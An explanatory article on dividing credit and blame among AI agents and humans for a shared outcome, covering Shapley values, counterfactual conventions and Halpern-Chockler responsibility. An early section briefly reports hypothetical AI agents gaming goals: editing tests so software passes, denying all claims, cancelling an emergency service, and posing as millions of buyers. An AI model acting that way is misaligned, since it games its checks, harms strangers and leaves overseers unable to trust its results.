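# Dividing credit among many AI agents and humans for a shared outcome

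## What has to be divided, and why is it hard?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much of a result to attribute to each person, machine or action behind it. The term is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour. Economists face the same problem when they ask how to pay a team, and lawyers face it when they ask whom to sue. Developers of language models face it because they now run models in groups. Moonshot AI describes its model Kimi K2.5 as directing up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps, and such a run may produce only one answer to grade.

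A team of three is enough to show the difficulty. A planning model P designs a piece of software, a coding model C writes it, and a human reviewer H checks it before the company ships it. Six months later the company learns what the software is worth. Suppose that it also knew what every smaller team would have achieved:

| Who takes part | Worth after six months (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|
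| C alone | 120 |
| P and C | 240 |
| C and H | 180 |
| P, C and H | 360 |
| Any group without C | 0 |

The 360 is the *shared outcome*, one result, scored by one number, that several contributors produced together. A *contributor* is any model, tool or person whose actions affect the outcome. *Credit* is the number, positive or negative, that some rule assigns to one contributor.

The obvious rule, crediting each member with what the team would have lost without them, gives out too much credit. Without P the team would have made 180 instead of 360, so P gets 180. Without H it would have made 240, so H gets 120. Without C there would be nothing to ship, so C gets all 360. These credits add up to 660, but the team made only 360. The excess arises because the three depend on one another. For example, a plan adds 120 when C works alone but 180 when there is also a reviewer.

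### Why anyone needs to divide a late result

A long-standing worry about AI is that people state goals badly and a capable system will then satisfy the wording but not the intent. In Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies*, for example, a coding agent that has to make software pass its tests might edit the tests, and an agent that has to clear a backlog of insurance claims might deny them all.

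Critics reply that perverse results of this kind are easy to spot, so somebody will notice the denied claims and mark the behaviour as bad, and further training will remove it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that a system that read commands too literally would fail tests in less critical settings, long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticises their essay on broad grounds, including its claim that human control is sufficient even without alignment (systems whose own aims are the right ones). Late results pose a narrower problem, which arises whether or not that claim is right.

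The critics' reply seems good for the insurance agent. It works less well when the damage becomes visible late, or to someone else. Another agent in *AIs as Modern Genies* cuts a company's costs by cancelling an essential emergency service, which nobody may miss until there is an emergency. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys a concert ticket by posing as millions of buyers in the online queue. A user who checked its work would see the ticket but not the harm to strangers.

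H is in much the same position, because she can correct only what is visible when she reads the code. Suppose the software later earns far less than everyone expected. Perhaps P planned for customers who never came, or C chose a database that slows down as the data grow. The company can still use the late result in training, which preserves much of the critics' argument, but it has to know whose action to penalise. If it penalises P and C alike, it discourages whatever the blameless model did well.

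Moonshot's engineers avoided this problem by training only the orchestrator, the model that splits up a task and hands out the pieces. Their technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives "credit assignment ambiguity" and unstable training as the two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. They note that some sub-agents may make mistakes even when the final answer is correct, and that a wrong answer doesn't mean they all did. The drawback is that frozen sub-agents learn nothing from the team's successes and failures.

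Research on assigning credit among several language-model agents is still thin. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work on credit assignment for language models up to the end of July 2026 and counts 56 core methods, of which four deal with several agents.

### How a score changes a model

The score is called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation; a language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. In *policy gradient* training, the model draws an action from its policy, and the action gets a number, the *training signal*. The trainer then computes which direction to move the model's parameters to make that action more probable, and moves them that way by an amount proportional to the signal. The update is X · ∇log π(a | h), where X is the signal, π the policy, a the action and h everything the model had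 seen before acting. Over many updates, actions followed by a higher signal become more likely.

A small calculation shows why the signal is often not the raw reward. Suppose C writes careful or hasty code with equal probability, and careful code leads to an outcome of 360 and hasty code to 300. If a single parameter sets the probability of careful code through the standard logistic function, ∇log π is +0.5 after careful code and −0.5 after hasty code. With the raw outcome as the signal, the update is +180 after careful code and −150 after hasty code. The average update, +15, correctly favors careful code, but each individual update is at least ten times that size, and half of them push toward hasty code.

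If the trainer now subtracts 330 from every outcome, the signal is +30 after careful code and −30 after hasty code, and the update is +15 in both cases. This removes the noise without changing the average update. The 330 is a *baseline*, a quantity that the trainer subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that, for teams in general, a baseline leaves an agent's average update unchanged if the baseline's average in a given situation does not depend on what that agent did.

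A training signal is called *gradient-correct* when its average update points in the direction that raises the whole team's expected outcome fastest. *Shared reward*, which gives every agent the entire outcome score, meets that standard. If agents P and C both receive 360, both learn in the right direction on average. But P's update also varies with the luck of C's draw, and as the number of agents grows, each one has to learn despite more of this random variation.

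### What would have happened otherwise

Most proposals for doing better rely on a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened had some action or contributor been different. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* defines an action's credit as the average difference between the reward that follows it and the reward that would follow a stated alternative, given the same starting point and the same rules for everything afterwards. The alternative has to be stated because the credit depends on it. For example, H's approval may look excellent compared with a refusal to ship, but poor compared with a request for two more weeks of testing.

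For whole contributors, the corresponding tool is the *group value function* v(S), which gives what each group S would have achieved. The table for P, C and H is an example. A member's *marginal contribution* to a group is the change in v when that member joins it. When the group is everyone else, this is the *leave-one-out contribution*, the rule that produced the 660.

Here too, someone must decide what it means for an agent to be absent. Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two conventions. Under *removal*, the experimenter deletes the agent and runs the rest of the system. Under *retention*, the experimenter keeps the agent but replaces its actual output with an average over what it would typically have produced. Suppose C's code was entirely typical of C. C's leave-one-out contribution is 360 under removal, because there is no product without a coder, and zero under retention, because another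 attempt by C would have done as well on average. Neither figure is wrong, but the running example uses removal.

Even when the convention is fixed, one number per contributor cannot carry all the information in v. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that such numbers can add up to the value of every possible group only when no contributor's marginal contribution depends on who else is in the group. In the example, the single-member groups would force C's number to be 120 and those of P and H to be zero, so the three together would be worth 120, not 360. Any rule that gives each contributor a single number therefore loses information, and rules differ in how they summarize v. The Shapley value, for instance, averages a contributor's marginal contribution over every order in which the team could form.

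In practice, nobody has the table. Three contributors make eight groups, counting the empty one, and the company observed only the group of all three, which produced 360. With 100 sub-agents, there are about 10^30 groups. Ordinary records do not fill the gaps. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, points to an orchestrator's decision to create a sub-agent. Once it has created one, the log has no record of how the same job would have gone without it. Comparing average results for jobs with and without a sub-agent does not isolate the sub-agent's effect, because the jobs the orchestrator chose to get help on differ from those it did alone.

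### When it happened and who did it

Working out what caused a result involves two problems. *Temporal* credit assignment means working out when the decisive action happened, and *structural* credit assignment means working out who took it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates the temporal problem with the textbook example of chess, where the player receives +1, 0 or −1 at the end, and the last move is rarely the one that won the game. Because the player acts alone, there is no structural problem. A committee that votes once has only the structural problem.

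The software team faces both questions. P may have written a sound plan in the first week and spoiled it in the fourth, while C wrote good code throughout. A rule that settles only the structural question would penalise everything P did, including the sound plan. The temporal question is large even for one model. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites one set-up in which agents repairing real software took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per task. If the trainer spreads the final score evenly over such a run, a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces argues informally, without a proof, that longer runs make this worse because the effect of any one decision becomes harder to tell from noise as more decisions share one score.

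Some designs score roles and rounds separately. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a team of agents that have fixed roles and work in rounds, with a module that merges each round's outputs. Language models acting as critics score the intermediate work. The scores by role show which agent's instructions to rewrite, and the scores by round show when to rewrite the merging module's instructions.

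This bookkeeping is easier when the team doesn't change. According to *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025), the usual methods assume a stationary environment, a fixed set of agents and a stable reward function. All three assumptions can fail within six months. The company may have replaced P with a newer model before the sales figures arrive, and the market may differ from the one P planned for. In a system like Kimi's, the orchestrator even decides during the work how many agents to use.

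### Teaching, accountability and payment

People want credit for different purposes, and a number that serves one of them can be useless for another.

To *teach* a model, the trainer needs a signal that moves it towards actions that raise the team's outcome. Ben-Gal and Tong state explicitly that these signals need not add up to any particular total. The calculation with the baseline shows that learning depends on the difference between the signal after one action and the signal after another. The signals need not be fair either. If C would learn faster from a signal ten times the size of P's, that would not make C more deserving.

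*Payment* divides a fixed sum, so if the company has 360 to distribute, the shares must total 360. Economists call this property efficiency or budget balance; a plainer name is *adding up*. The leave-one-out credits of 180, 360 and 120 fail because they total 660. The signal that taught C so well also fails, because as a wage it would pay C 30 for careful code and charge it 30 for a hasty version that still earned the company 300. The parties will also want to know the rule before they start work, and knowing it will change how they behave.

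*Accountability* is about who should answer for a particular past event. This depends on things that v(S) leaves out, such as what a contributor could have foreseen and what its job was. If H approved code with a flaw that no competent reviewer could have found, few people would hold her accountable, even if rejecting the code would have prevented a large loss. Shares of blame also don't have to add up to a fixed total. If two guards both fall asleep and a thief walks in, each may be fully to blame. A trainer wants an average over many similar jobs, but that average doesn't establish what either guard did that night.

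### Why outcomes alone do not reveal who contributed

Ben-Gal and Tong show with a very small constructed example that a team's outcomes alone are not enough to determine how to divide credit, however many outcomes a company observes.

Two agents each toss a fair coin and output 0 or 1. A mechanism publishes one of the two outputs, and the reward equals the published number. System A always publishes the output of agent 1, and system B always publishes that of agent 2. Four cases are equally likely:

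| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward in system A | Reward in system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agents behave identically in both systems, and in both the reward is 1 with probability one half. Agent 1 determines the reward entirely in system A and not at all in system B. Ben-Gal and Tong measure this by how far knowing agent 1's action shifts the expected reward, which is one half, up or down, in system A and zero in system B. A rule that takes only the distribution of rewards as its input must give agent 1 the same credit in both systems, so that credit is wrong in at least one of them. The construction can be built into any system with two or more agents, whether they work in parallel or in sequence.

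The result applies only to rewards without a record of who did what. If the company also logs the actions, it can tell the systems apart within a few dozen rounds, because the reward matches agent 1's output every time in system A but only half the time in system B. Ben-Gal and Tong prove more generally that, with unlimited data, a predictor fitted to pairs of actions and rewards recovers the expected reward given any group's outputs.

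That remedy works because the agents vary their actions at random, independently of one another given what they have all seen, so each round is a small experiment. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* shows what can go wrong without this randomness. In its example, an agent sees a fact that the log omits, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and always chooses the action that matches it. The reward is always 1. This log is consistent with two possibilities. In the first, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 succeeds only when it matches the fact, so action 1 is better by one half on average. In the second, the two actions swap roles, and action 1 is worse by one half. Nobody can therefore recover even the sign of the credit from text, action and outcome alone.

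The company with P, C and H has less data than either construction assumes, because it has only one product and one sales figure. Even a complete log would give it only the equivalent of one row of the coin table. If that row is the one in which both agents output 1, systems A and B produce the same payoff.

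## How does the Shapley value divide an outcome?

Suppose for now that the company knows what every group of contributors would have earned. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to turn those figures into one number per contributor. If the team assembles one member at a time, each newcomer is credited with the change in value that their arrival brings. That change depends on who is already there, so Shapley's method averages it over every possible order of arrival. This average is the contributor's *Shapley value*.

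Three contributors can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | P | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, H | 0 | 240 | 120 |
| P, H, C | 0 | 360 | 0 |
| C, P, H | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| C, H, P | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| H, P, C | 0 | 360 | 0 |
| H, C, P | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| **Average** | **80** | **230** | **50** |

Each row totals 360 because its steps lead from an empty group, worth nothing, to the full team, worth 360. The averages therefore total 360 too. C gets the largest share because no group earns anything until C arrives. H gets the smallest because in half of the orders she arrives before there is any code to review.

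In symbols, contributor i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of contributors, |S| is the size of group S, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For P, this gives 1/3 · 0 + 1/6 · 120 + 1/6 · 0 + 1/3 · 180 = 80.

Leave-one-out credit uses only the last of these terms. The *Banzhaf index*, which John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s to analyse weighted voting, weights all groups equally. P adds 0 to the empty group, 120 to C, 0 to H and 180 to C and H together, so P's index is the average of these amounts, 75.

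| Rule | P | C | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 180 | 360 | 120 | 660 |
| Banzhaf | 75 | 225 | 45 | 345 |
| Shapley | 80 | 230 | 50 | 360 |

*Value theory without symmetry*, following the game theorist Guillermo Owen, uses a device that helps explain the totals. Each contributor arrives independently at a random time between 0 and 1. If all times are equally likely, each contributor is present at time t with probability t, and the group present has an expected value of 120t + 180t² + 60t³. This value grows at the rate 120 + 360t + 180t², which is 660 at t = 1, 345 at t = ½, and 360 on average over the interval.

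The 660 and the 345 measure how much the company's average result depends on contributors turning up, so neither is a sum of money that anyone could share out. The 660 means that if each contributor independently failed to turn up one time in a thousand, the company would lose about 0.66 on average. The 345 is the same measure for a team whose members each turn up half the time.

### The axioms and what they prove

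Shapley's argument for his rule was a theorem. Only one rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- *Adding up*: the credits sum to the value of the full team.
- *Symmetry*: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them receive the same credit.
- *Zero for the irrelevant*: a contributor who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the outcome is the sum of two outcomes, such as sales in two countries, each contributor's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

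Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms because its version of adding up also covers irrelevance. Under that axiom, if only the members of a group T ever affect the outcome, they share all of v(T).

Simpler rules break at least one condition. Equal shares of 120 would reward even someone who made no difference. Leave-one-out credits don't add up to 360, and scaling them down so that they do (about 98 for P, 196 for C and 65 for H) violates additivity, so the shares could change if the accountant treated two countries as two outcomes. Scaling also fails when all the credits are zero. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Each has a leave-one-out credit of zero because the other would still have invented it, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them half.

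The running example illustrates the proof that only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms. The company's table is the sum of four simple games: one produces 120 whenever C is present, another 120 whenever P and C both are, a third 60 whenever C and H both are, and the last 60 only when all three are. In each game, the necessary contributors are interchangeable and the others add nothing, so the axioms require an equal split among the necessary ones. By additivity, each contributor's total is the sum of their shares, so P gets 60 + 20 = 80, C gets 120 + 60 + 30 + 20 = 230, and H gets 30 + 20 = 50. Any table can be broken up this way, though some of the pieces may be negative.

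This derivation relies heavily on additivity, which is probably the condition with the least obvious appeal as a principle of fairness. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, Young (1982) proved that additivity can be replaced with *strong monotonicity*, which requires that if a contributor adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another, its credit in the first game is at least as large. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies this condition along with symmetry and the requirement that credits add up to the total outcome. Together, these conditions also imply that irrelevant contributors get zero credit.

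Young's condition implies that a contributor's credit can depend only on its own marginal contributions. H adds 60 to C, 120 to P and C together, and nothing to any other group. In a second project, C and H earn 60 together, all three earn 120, and every other group earns nothing. H adds the same amounts there, so her credit must be the same in both projects. P adds 60 in the second project when both others are present and nothing otherwise. The same is true in a third project, where all three earn 60 together and smaller groups earn nothing. Symmetry gives each contributor 20 in the third project, so P also gets 20 in the second. C and H are interchangeable in the second project, so they split the remaining 100 equally, and H gets 50 in both the second project and the original. The same reasoning gives P 80 in the original, which leaves 230 for C.

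The axioms relate credits across many games, most of which the company will never play. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that, to determine the Shapley value of a given game, it is enough to impose the axioms on the games formed by adding and subtracting its subgames. Someone who cares about a single project must still accept claims about hypothetical ones.

The theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms and the table must also accept the credits of 80, 230 and 50. The axioms may not suit every purpose, and they do not require that a contributor who raises its own credit also improves the team's result. Training, for example, does not need credits that add up to the total outcome. *Value Theory without Efficiency* (Neyman, Dubey and Weber, 1981) characterises the rules that remain when adding up is optional. These rules are called *semivalues*, and they include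 both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index.

### Why should every order count equally?

Critics of the Shapley value call the uniform average arbitrary. The running example supports their criticism, because H cannot review code that C has not written. If we keep only the three orders in which H comes after C, the averages become 100 for P, 160 for C and 100 for H. These also total 360, but H's credit has doubled. If we keep only the actual order of the work (P, then C, then H), P gets nothing for the plan.

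The usual reply is that the uniform average follows from the axioms. The axiom that matters here is symmetry. Without it, according to *Value theory without symmetry*, the rules that can remain are the random-order values, which average marginal contributions over orders that need not be equally likely. Symmetry rules out favouring some orders, because doing so would treat contributors differently even when they are interchangeable in v.

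This is a good reply if v contains everything relevant about the contributors, but often it doesn't. The table doesn't record that reviewing comes after coding, or that H's job was to catch mistakes. Someone who thinks such facts should affect the division has a reason to reject symmetry, and without symmetry the theorem no longer supports equal weights. Counting every order equally still has a practical advantage, because contributors earn no extra credit by waiting. Sempere gives the example of a donor who waits until another has paid and then claims the whole benefit of completing the project.

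### What a single number leaves out

The Shapley credits add up to the outcome only for the full team. P and C have a combined credit of 310, but without H they would have earned 240. Using H's credit to predict the loss from removing H would therefore give 50, when the actual loss would be 120.

No other choice of fixed numbers avoids such errors when contributors interact. If the numbers added up correctly for every group, they would also be correct for a group of one, so each contributor's number would equal what that contributor would earn alone. Every larger group would then be worth the sum of what its members would earn alone, so each member would add the same amount whoever else was present. But contributors who interact, such as H, add different amounts depending on who else is present.

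Ben-Gal and Tong therefore let a contributor's number depend on who is already there. They require only that, in whatever order a group assembles, its members' numbers add up to the group's value. This requirement determines every number. If the members of S arrive first and i comes next, the numbers before i's must total v(S), and the numbers including i's must total v(S with i). So i's number must be the difference, v(S with i) − v(S), which is called i's marginal contribution.

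For three contributors there are twelve such numbers, four each. The Shapley value of P is a weighted average of P's four, so it doesn't show that P is worth 120 without a reviewer and 180 with one. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that their result limits what fixed numbers can represent about groups but doesn't rule out using a single number as a training signal.

### Choosing what absence means

Nobody observes v, so the table depends on how the analyst defines absence. The analyst can delete the contributor (removal), redraw its action from its usual behaviour (retention), or compare its action with the best alternative that was open to it.

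Take again C's choice between careful code, worth 360, and hasty code, worth 300. With P and H fixed, C's contribution is:

| What C wrote | C deleted | C's code redrawn | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful code | +360 | +30 | 0 |
| Hasty code | +300 | −30 | −60 |

Deletion gives hasty code a large positive credit because any product is better than none. Redrawing compares the code with C's average of 330, so it shows whether the work was good or bad for C. Under this method, a consistently terrible coder would get about zero. Comparing the code with the best alternative never gives positive credit, and somebody has to know what the best alternative was.

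These differences carry over to the Shapley value and affect what its credits add up to. The total is always the value of the full team minus the value of the empty team. Under deletion, the empty team earns nothing, so the credits divide the whole 360. Under redrawing, everybody in the "empty" team behaves as usual, so the credits divide only the gap between the actual result and the team's average result. With best alternatives, the credits are a form of blame, because they divide the shortfall from the best achievable result.

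Redundancy can also make the conventions give different results. Ben-Gal and Tong describe a router, a program that picks one of several answers. It picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a correct answer scores 1. When both answers are correct, deleting agent 1 doesn't change the score, so its contribution is zero. But if agent 1 is usually right only half the time and the router's probabilities stay the same, redrawing its answer would lower the expected score by 0.4, which is its contribution under that convention.

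Some systems also stop working when an agent is removed from the middle, so deletion doesn't always define a value, as redrawing does. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) instead replace absent agents with a fixed baseline, which may do nothing or be a frozen reference model. They replay the original run up to the absent agent's first turn, then have the remaining agents write new messages from there. An agent can receive negative credit if the team does worse with it than with its baseline.

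The paper states that the credits sum to the system's score, but this holds only if a team made up entirely of baseline models would score zero. If the baseline team would score 0.60 and the real team scores 0.85, the credits total 0.25 rather than 0.85. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

### The cost of the missing groups

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the worth of every possible group of contributors. A team of n contributors has 2ⁿ groups, so ten contributors have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million.

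Sampling reduces the number of groups an analyst must evaluate. The analyst adds the contributors one by one in a random order, records how much value each adds, and repeats with new orders. Each contributor's average approaches its Shapley value as the number of orders grows. With 100 sub-agents, a thousand random orders would take about 100,000 group evaluations, compared with 10³⁰ for the exact calculation. The credits in each order sum to the full team's value, so the averages do too, even if the individual estimates are still rough.

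The error in these estimates depends on how much a contributor's added value varies with who has already joined. The six amounts for P in the table of orders have a standard deviation of about 82. For a contributor with that spread in a large team, 100 random orders leave a typical error of about 8, and getting it below 1 takes nearly 7,000 orders. Sempere quotes a textbook passage saying that there is no good rule of thumb for how many samples to take.

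These figures also assume that each group's value is exact. A language model writes something different on every rerun, so both of the group values that are subtracted to get a marginal contribution are noisy. Reruns are impractical when the result takes six months to arrive, because the company would have to ship one version without a plan and another without a review, and wait half a year for each.

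### Building v from a single run

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids reruns by constructing v from the log of one run. The method needs a rubric, a weighted list of points that a grader checks in the final answer. For each point that the answer satisfies, a language model traces the relevant content back through the messages to the agents that introduced, passed on or combined it. The method then finds the smallest sets of agents whose work was enough to support the point. A group's value is the total weight of the points that its members could support without help from other agents. The method applies the usual Shapley formula to these values to calculate each agent's share.

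Suppose one agent finds a key piece of evidence, another rewrites it, and a third writes the answer from the original wording. The Shapley value gives the finder and the writer half the credit each. The rewriter gets none, because the other two could produce the answer without the rewrite.

Jiang and colleagues prove that their credits equal the classical Shapley values under conditions that include the log containing everything relevant and the order of work not affecting what a group achieves. They tested their method on 50 medical questions with a team of three agents. The exact calculation took about 96 model calls per question, leave-one-out took 55, and their method took 14. Their method's ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact ranking, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a language model used to judge the contributions as a whole.

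The conditions were favourable because the agents worked on separate subproblems, so the theorem's assumptions held by design, and because the main analysis left out rubric items on which the baseline judge was inconsistent. For four more complicated workflows, Jiang and colleagues had no correct division to compare with, so they corrupted each agent's output and measured how far the score fell. The average rank correlation between the credits and the fall in score was 0.87 for medium and strong corruption, and 0.61 for weak corruption. Some agents contributed little content but could still make the whole system fail.

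Jiang and colleagues do not claim that a run has one true graph, although different analysing models gave similar credits in their tests. A deeper limitation is that a log records only what the team used, while v should also reflect what the team could have managed without. Suppose the log shows that all of C's code followed P's plan and that H's corrections account for 120 of the 360. A value function built from that log would give C no value without P, and the resulting credits would be 160 for P, 160 for C and 40 for H. But the company's own table has C earning 120 alone, because C can work without a plan.

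A sales figure is also a problem for this method because no rubric connects the dollars to particular parts of the plan or the code.

### Shapley value or counterfactual credit?

Much of the debate over the Shapley value comes from people who want to do good with limited money and wonder how much credit to claim for a joint success. Sempere argues that leave-one-out credit, which this literature calls counterfactual impact, leads them to choose worse projects. In one example, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. The joint project needs both donations, so each donor gets a leave-one-out credit of 15 for it and prefers it to the separate project's 10. Together they produce 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value gives each donor only 7.5 for the joint project, so both choose the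 separate ones.

Critics reply that if the other donor in this example had already paid $1,000 towards the joint project, comparing Shapley values would lead the remaining donor to the worse choice. Contributing to the joint project would add 15 units and the alternative would add 10, but their Shapley values are 7.5 and 10, so the donor would choose the alternative.

A similar problem can arise before anyone has paid. A donor might be choosing between two programmes. The first would save three lives, and another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it anyway. The second would save one life and has no other likely funder. If both donors fund the first programme, the Shapley value credits each with 1.5 lives. That makes the first programme look better than the second, even though the donation would almost certainly make no difference there.

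Defenders answer that these calculations misapply the rule. They say a payment that nobody can take back should be treated as a fixed condition, like the price of the project, and the donor who made it should no longer count as a player in the game. With that correction, the second donor's Shapley value for completing the joint project is 15, which favours the right choice. Some add that few decisions are as final as they look, because large donors deal with one another year after year and adjust to each other's habits.

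The correction seems right to the extent that the other decisions are fixed, but the answer then depends on a judgement about whose choices are still open, which the axioms don't specify. If everyone else's choices are fixed, only one player remains, and, as Sempere notes, a sole agent's Shapley value equals its counterfactual impact.

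## How do counterfactual measures assign responsibility and blame?

The Shapley value divides a quantity, but after a failed launch, people often want to know whose actions caused the failure. Lawyers have long used the *but-for test* for this, under which an action caused an event if the event would not have happened without it. If H could have prevented the failure by rejecting the code, her approval is a but-for cause, and so is C's decision to write the faulty code.

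The but-for test is leave-one-out credit applied to an event that either happens or doesn't, and it fails in the same way when more people act than the result requires. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of eleven people voting for one of two candidates. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of his six voters is a but-for cause of his victory. If he wins 11–0, none of them is, because he would still have won without any one vote. The test could be applied to groups, since any six voters could have changed the result together, but that doesn't settle how responsible each voter is.

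The but-for test can also miss a cause when something else would have produced the same outcome slightly later. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test, even though it broke the bottle.

### What makes an action an actual cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with both cases by asking whether the event would have depended on the action if something else had been different. The imagined difference is a *contingency*. For any voter in the 11–0 vote, a suitable contingency is that five of the others voted for the loser. The count would then be 6–5, and the result would depend on that voter. Every voter is therefore an *actual cause* of the victory.

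Without some limit on contingencies, Billy's throw would count as a cause as well, because the bottle would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. To set a limit, Halpern and Pearl start from a causal model, a list of variables with a rule that determines each one from the others. The bottle model has separate variables for whether each person throws and whether each rock hits. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. An action is an actual cause of an event if it meets these conditions:

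- The action and the event both happened.
- Under some contingency, the event happens with the action but not without it. With the action, it must also still happen if any of the variables outside the contingency return to their actual values.
- Nothing in the action is superfluous, so "Suzy threw a rock and sneezed" is not a cause.

Suzy's throw counts as a cause because, under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters only if she throws. For Billy's throw, the obvious contingency is that Suzy doesn't throw. If we also hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole even though he throws, so his throw is not a cause.

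Whether a counterfactual measure counts an action as a cause depends on the causal model, including which alternative actions it allows. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent when 14 units are enough to injure someone. If the larger polluter could only have discharged all 15 units or none, the smaller discharge is not a cause, because 15 units are already enough to injure and 13 alone are not. If the larger polluter could instead have discharged 4 units, the smaller discharge is a cause, because adding 13 units to those 4 would lead to an injury. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because it turns a vague dispute about causes into a dispute about which model describes the world better. A language model can write almost anything, so someone has to decide which of its possible outputs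 to include in the causal model as alternatives.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a different remedy, the NESS test, under which an action is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the event. Each vote in an 11–0 election passes, because it belongs to a set of six votes that was enough to win. Halpern objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. Suppose that Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoned tea seems sufficient for her death, but it didn't kill her.

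### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, so a voter in an 11–0 landslide counts as a cause just as much as a majority voter in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern define an action's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the action decisive. An action that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each majority voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1,001–0 election, each voter has degree 1/501.

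A degree of responsibility measures how close an action came to deciding the result, so the degrees need not add up to 1. They total 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide. Shapley values would total 1 in both elections, with 1/6 for each of the six voters in the first and 1/11 for each of the eleven in the second. Degrees of responsibility therefore suit accountability but not payment, which requires shares of a fixed total.

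The measure also requires an event, and the company has a sales figure. It could set a target and ask who was responsible for reaching it. If we use the company's table and treat each contributor's absence as the alternative, the degrees are:

| Event (thousands of dollars) | P | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product earned at least 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The product earned at least 150 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
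| The product earned at least 200 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The product earned at least 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the target rises, H's degree goes from 0 to 1/2, back to 0 and then to 1. At 150, she would be decisive if P were absent, because C alone earns only 120. At 200, the company can't reach the target without P, and with P and C it doesn't need her. At 300, it needs everyone. H did the same work in every row, so if a trainer used these degrees as a training signal, the signal would vary widely with an arbitrary choice of target.

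Counting changes also ignores the size of each contribution. Halpern imagines two people, one with eight votes and one with three, who both vote for the winner. If they can split their votes, the smaller voter has degree 1/2, because he would be decisive if the other split 4–4. He would still have degree 1/2 with a single vote against 1,000. Halpern suggests using the fraction of the larger voter's possible changes that would make the smaller one decisive, which is 3/8 in the first example. He cites evidence that people judge responsibility partly by the number of changes required, and later evidence that they also consider how many ways an action could become decisive.

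### What the contributor knew

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define a contributor's *degree of blame* as the responsibility it could have expected to bear, given what it knew when it acted. This is the average of its degrees of responsibility in all the situations it thought possible, weighted by the probability it assigned to each situation.

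"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. None of them knows who has the bullet, and if each believes that all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The distinction matters when a result comes late, because knowledge changes while the company waits. Suppose H thought there was a 5% chance that the code had a fatal flaw, and that rejecting the code would have prevented the failure. Her degree of blame is 0.05. If a routine test that she skipped would have raised her estimate to 80%, her degree of blame is 0.8 when judged by what she should have known. Six months later, when everyone knows about the flaw, her degree of blame judged in hindsight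 is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these three states of knowledge as relevant.

Only the hindsight figure is easy to calculate after six months. To calculate the others, the company needs a record of the information H had in front of her and the inputs P and C received at the time. It has to save those inputs before it replaces either model. Even with a complete log, an investigator could not tell what probability a model put on failure, and would have to estimate what a competent model could have inferred.

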